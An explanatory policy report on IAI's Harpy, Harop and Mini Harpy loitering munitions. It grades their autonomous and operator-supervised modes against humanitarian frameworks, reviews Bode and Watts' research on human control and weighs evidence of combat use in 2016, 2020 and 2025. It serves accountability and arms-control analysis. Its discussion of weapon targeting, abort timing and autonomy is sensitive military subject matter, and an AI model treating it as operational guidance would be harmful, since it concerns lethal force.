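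IAI markets the Mini Harpy for both supervised and fully autonomous use. When IAI announced it in February 2019, the company promised that operators would stay in control until the very end and could call off an attack whenever they chose, as Lappin reports in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. IAI's product page also offers "Fully Autonomous operation as an option".

An IAI executive told Lappin that Mini Harpy was meant for targets that "blink" for a few seconds, and that it destroys them within seconds. An operator therefore has very little time to think, which gives customers a reason to choose the autonomous option. The camera may help, because it lets an operator keep watching a radar that has stopped transmitting.

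| | Harpy | Harop | Mini Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Radar emissions | Camera images, and radar emissions if fitted with a seeker | Both |
| Who decides to attack | The weapon | The operator, according to IAI | The operator or the weapon, depending on the mode |
| Who can stop an attack | Nobody, without a link | The operator | The operator, at least in the supervised mode |
| Endurance | About 6–9 hours | 9 hours | 80 minutes to 2 hours |

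### What a link changes, and what a camera changes

If IAI added a two-way link to Harpy and changed nothing else, the operator would learn that the seeker had matched a type of radar, and roughly where. That would be enough to call off the attack if a ceasefire had begun, if friendly troops held the position, or if the map showed a town there. The operator would need a camera to notice a bus beside the radar or herders camped in the desert, and even a camera might not show a wounded soldier inside the radar's cabin.

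Harpy is still an autonomous weapon, though a human-supervised one, if an operator can only veto its attacks. If it must wait for an operator's approval, most rules for autonomous weapons no longer apply because it doesn't attack without further human intervention.

The grades in the table come from applying the frameworks to the wide mission, the six-hour search over two towns, as if Harpy had a reliable link and a camera. No assessor has published these grades.

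| Framework | No link | Operator can veto | Operator must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI–ICRC report, 2020 | Fail | Doubtful | Probable pass |
| ICRC position, 2021 | Fail | Fail | Outside the rules |
| Geneva text, December 2025 | Probable fail | Probable pass | Outside the rules |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fail | Fail | Fail, unless the operator also chooses the target |
| Article 36 | Fail | Doubtful | Probable pass |
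| Human Rights Watch | Fail | Fail on a strict reading | Probable pass |

An operator's power to veto an attack is of limited help. The ICRC's 2021 position requires limits on time, area and surroundings as well as supervision, so supervision doesn't make up for letting a weapon loiter over two towns for six hours. The 2020 report is more flexible but warns that people are bad at watching machines for hours. Requiring the operator to approve each attack works better because the weapon doesn't strike if the operator is distracted or the link fails.

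The tight mission, the twenty-minute search over empty desert, satisfies the Geneva text and the later PAX criteria even without a link to an operator. Adding a veto also satisfies the ICRC's 2021 position, under which the missing link was the mission's only clear fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want an operator to approve the strike, and Human Rights Watch probably would too. A camera matters less here because there are probably no people in the search area.

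### Should the design or the mode decide the grade?

Users can operate the Mini Harpy as either a supervised weapon or an autonomous one, and there is a good case for grading it by the mode they select. The law of armed conflict sets rules for attacks, and an attack that an operator has properly examined and approved is no worse because the weapon also has an autonomous mode. If the weapon were graded by its design, armies would also get no credit for keeping a person in control.

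It would also cover many weapons. Bode and Watts found signs of target-recognition software in at least eight of the 24 munitions they studied, although manufacturers present most of the 24 as supervised. Dawn's *All you need to know about Israel-made Harop drones used by India* suggests that even Harop could count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

The case for grading by design is that outsiders can't see which mode a weapon is in. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts's submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, concludes that researchers generally can't determine whether a system is an autonomous weapon, because they can't verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. The mode can also change under pressure, because a force with an autonomous option will be tempted to use it if an enemy jams the link. The head of AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, has said that greater autonomy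 will make its loitering missiles less vulnerable to electronic countermeasures.

The Geneva definition and the Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons already lean towards design, because both look beyond the mode that users select.

Which mode to grade should probably depend on the decision at hand. Officials who buy, export or review Mini Harpy should grade its most autonomous mode, because they can't know how its users will operate it in a later war. Someone investigating a particular strike should grade the mode used. A force that says an operator approved the strike ought to have a record of the approval. Without one, it is safer to assume the strike used the autonomous mode.

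Mini Harpy's autonomous mode might deserve a worse grade than Harpy's, depending on what it can target. IAI advertises the weapon against "emitting and non-emitting" targets but doesn't say which of them it can attack on its own. If the autonomous mode uses only the radiation seeker, Mini Harpy is close to a small Harpy with less than six hours' endurance. If it also picks targets from camera images, its target profile could include vehicles, and it would be harder to argue that everything in the profile is military by nature.

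### Bode and Watts: why an abort button may not be enough

Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, wanted to know whether loitering munitions had already changed what armies accept as human control. They catalogued 24 munitions, eight of them Israeli, made by companies in ten states. They chose weapons from both established and newer producers, including weapons used in combat and some that never entered service. They left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because they doubted that it was a loitering munition.

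Bode and Watts did not choose the munitions at random, so the proportions in their sample don't describe the whole market. For each munition, they gathered brochures, official statements, trade journalism and social media posts, and recorded the claims in them about autonomous flight, autonomous attack and the operator's role. They also wrote case studies of Libya, the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine.

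Harpy is an exception in the catalogue. It has no camera, and neither does Taiwan's Chien Hsiang. Most of the other munitions have a camera and a data link, and their manufacturers say an operator must approve each strike. Most also have an abort function. Bode and Watts therefore don't simply class them as autonomous weapons.

Bode and Watts nevertheless doubt that approval and an abort button guarantee meaningful control, for several reasons:

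- **Stress.** Advertisements show operators in calm surroundings, but a soldier who launches a munition from a backpack may be under fire.
- **Over-trust.** An operator may accept the target that the software suggests without examining it, or know too little about the surroundings to question it.
- **Workload.** WB Group, a Polish manufacturer, claims that one person can control ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack.
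- **Latent autonomy.** A weapon that can already find and strike a target may need only a change of policy to do so without approval.

An abort button also has physical limits. Elbit, another Israeli company, says operators of its SkyStriker can abort until two seconds before impact. At Harpy NG's listed top speed of 417 km/h, two seconds is about 230 metres of flight. The operator must notice a bystander, decide and react before that point, and the picture may be delayed.

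These doubts apply unevenly to Harop. Its operators can work far behind the front, and its nine-hour endurance gives them time to look again, so stress and haste should be smaller problems than for a soldier with a backpack. Over-trust is harder to dismiss, but Bode and Watts base their evidence for it on earlier automation research and their own study of air-defence systems, not on observation of Harop crews. Their argument is a good reason not to treat the button as proof of control, but it doesn't show how often operators fail to use the button properly.

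The study's main weakness is its choice of sources, as its authors acknowledge. Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers and play it down when critics are watching. STM of Turkey advertised its Kargu-2 with "both autonomous and manual modes". After a United Nations panel suggested in 2021 that Kargu-2s had attacked fighters in Libya without supervision, STM said that an operator always performed the strike. *Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a blog post based on the study, points out that much of what anyone knows about these weapons comes from the companies selling them.

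They are also advocates who produced the study with Article 36. They want a treaty that keeps direct human assessment of each target, limits time and area, and bars loitering munitions from populated areas when they function as autonomous weapons. The wide mission would break all of these rules, and the tight mission only the first, because nobody assesses the target after launch.

### Long service, but little known use

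Harpy has been on sale for decades, and IAI says several air forces operate it. Bode and Watts list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers, and Chile as a suspected buyer. None of this shows that anyone has fired Harpy in combat.

Bode and Watts date the first suspected combat use of any loitering munition to April 2016, when Azerbaijan used Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh. If they are right, Harpy had no known combat use in the decades before that. This weakens the argument from precedent for accepting the weapon, because governments that tolerated Harpy in storage may not have considered what it would do in combat.

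The 2016 case also shows why it matters to distinguish Harop from Harpy. Armenia's defence ministry said a Harop had struck a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven. *Time* magazine asked whether they were the first people killed by a killer robot. A bus doesn't normally transmit like an air-defence radar, so a radiation seeker is unlikely to have homed in on it. An operator more probably picked it out on video, in which case the strike is not evidence of how Harpy selects targets.

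Azerbaijan used Harops again, and extensively, in the 2020 war, according to CTech. Video appears to show one destroying the radar of an Armenian S-300 missile system. Azerbaijan also reportedly turned old Antonov An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted decoys. Armenian radars tracked the biplanes, and Harops homed in on the radar signals. Harpy was designed for this job, but it's unclear whether an operator approved the Harop strikes. Some accounts call Harop "Harpy-2", so a search for Harpy's combat record easily turns up Harop's instead.

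### Did India use Harpy in May 2025?

The best evidence that Harpy itself has been used in combat comes from the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan. On 8 May 2025, India's defence ministry said its forces had attacked air-defence radars and systems in several places in Pakistan, and that it had "reliably learnt" that one system at Lahore was out of action. The statement, as quoted in Outlook Business' *India Neutralises Pak's Drone Barrage*, doesn't name a weapon.

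The Indian news agency ANI reported that India had used Harpys against air defences in Pakistan (Nautiyal, 2025, *India's Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan*). The opening of the report gives no source for this. NDTV also named Harpy, but it describes the weapon in nearly the same words as ANI, so the two reports probably shouldn't count as independent.

Pakistan identified the drones India used as Harops. Its army first claimed to have shot down 12, according to Globes' *Pakistan claims success intercepting India's IAI suicide drones*, and later 25. Asia News Network's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan* reports that one drone got through and injured four soldiers, and that ANI had instead identified the drones as Harpys.

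The physical evidence is inconclusive. The Express Tribune reports that Pakistan recovered an intact engine made by the British company UAV Engines. Harpy NG shares Harop's airframe, so an engine may not be enough to tell them apart. A camera turret would be much better evidence of Harop.

Ten days later, The News (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, reported that India had sent over 200 drones between 7 and 10 May, including Harops and Harpys. Its defence source said the drones also sent back locations after detecting a radar. If that is true of the Harpys, they had at least a one-way link, but that doesn't mean an operator could call them off.

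Later Indian coverage is inconclusive. An article in a collection of press cuttings from DRDO, India's defence research agency, credits Harop with the successes but says only that some are "believed to have" destroyed air-defence systems. TWZ also considered Harop a sensible guess, but noted that India hadn't said what it used.

India owns Harpy and had a suitable mission for it in May 2025, and there were reports from both countries that India used it. Its use is therefore plausible, perhaps more likely than not, but unconfirmed. The evidence that India used Harop is stronger. No public account gives the search area, loiter time or mode for either weapon, so it is unclear whether India flew something like the wide mission or the tight one.

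The results were apparently modest. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* calls the number of air-defence systems neutralised "almost negligible" compared with the number of drones launched, and predicts that both countries will turn to long-range anti-radiation missiles. That count may understate the drones' effect because it excludes radars that stayed off. A move to missiles would reduce loitering, which most of the frameworks treat as a problem.

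It is unsettled whether any army used Harpy in combat in 2026. In June of that year, the American company Palladyne AI agreed to manufacture Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy and market them to the US Department of War, according to Singsit (2026), *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems*. The agreement gave IAI a route into a new market. If the department buys Harpy or Mini Harpy, the Pentagon's little-used senior review could have a case to decide.

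### Why a clean record proves little

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a mistaken attack by Harpy. Dawn accuses India of targeting civilian sites in 2025, but the accusation appears in an article about Harop and doesn't identify a Harpy strike.

The lack of reported mistakes may mean that Harpy works well, that hardly anyone has fired it, or that mistakes have stayed secret. Radar sites are usually closed to journalists, their owners may not want to admit a loss, and the attacking force may not know what its weapon hit. The explosion also destroys much of the evidence.

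If Harpy destroyed the radar of a busy civilian airport, pilots and passengers would soon notice. The lack of such reports is therefore some evidence that Harpy has not often struck civilian radars, provided that armies have used it near them. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that Harpy has not killed bystanders beside military radars, because journalists might attribute those deaths to an unidentified drone.

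How much a clean record shows also depends on the number of launches. If an air force had launched 20 Harpys on similar missions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate 20 launches would all go right about one time in twenty. After 200 launches without an error, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.5 per cent. If outsiders hear of only one mistake in five, the limits rise to about 70 and 7 per cent. Harpy's users haven't published the number of launches, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

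Even a long record without mistakes would cover only the kind of mission flown. Two hundred short searches over desert would be weak evidence of how Harpy would perform in a six-hour search over towns. A single documented mistake would not rule out every use of Harpy either, because an outdated signal library, a decoy and a radar parked beside a school would be different failures that need different remedies.

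Investigators would need to know the programmed area and duration, the contents of the library, the mode, and any messages between the weapon and its crew. Armies have reasons to keep much of this secret, above all the library, from which an enemy could learn which radars are safe to switch on. They could disclose the rest more easily. Watts cites a precedent in Geneva, where the United States explained how it divides the work between people and automation in C-RAM, a system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A similar account of Harpy could at least show whether its users fly it without a link, and for how long.
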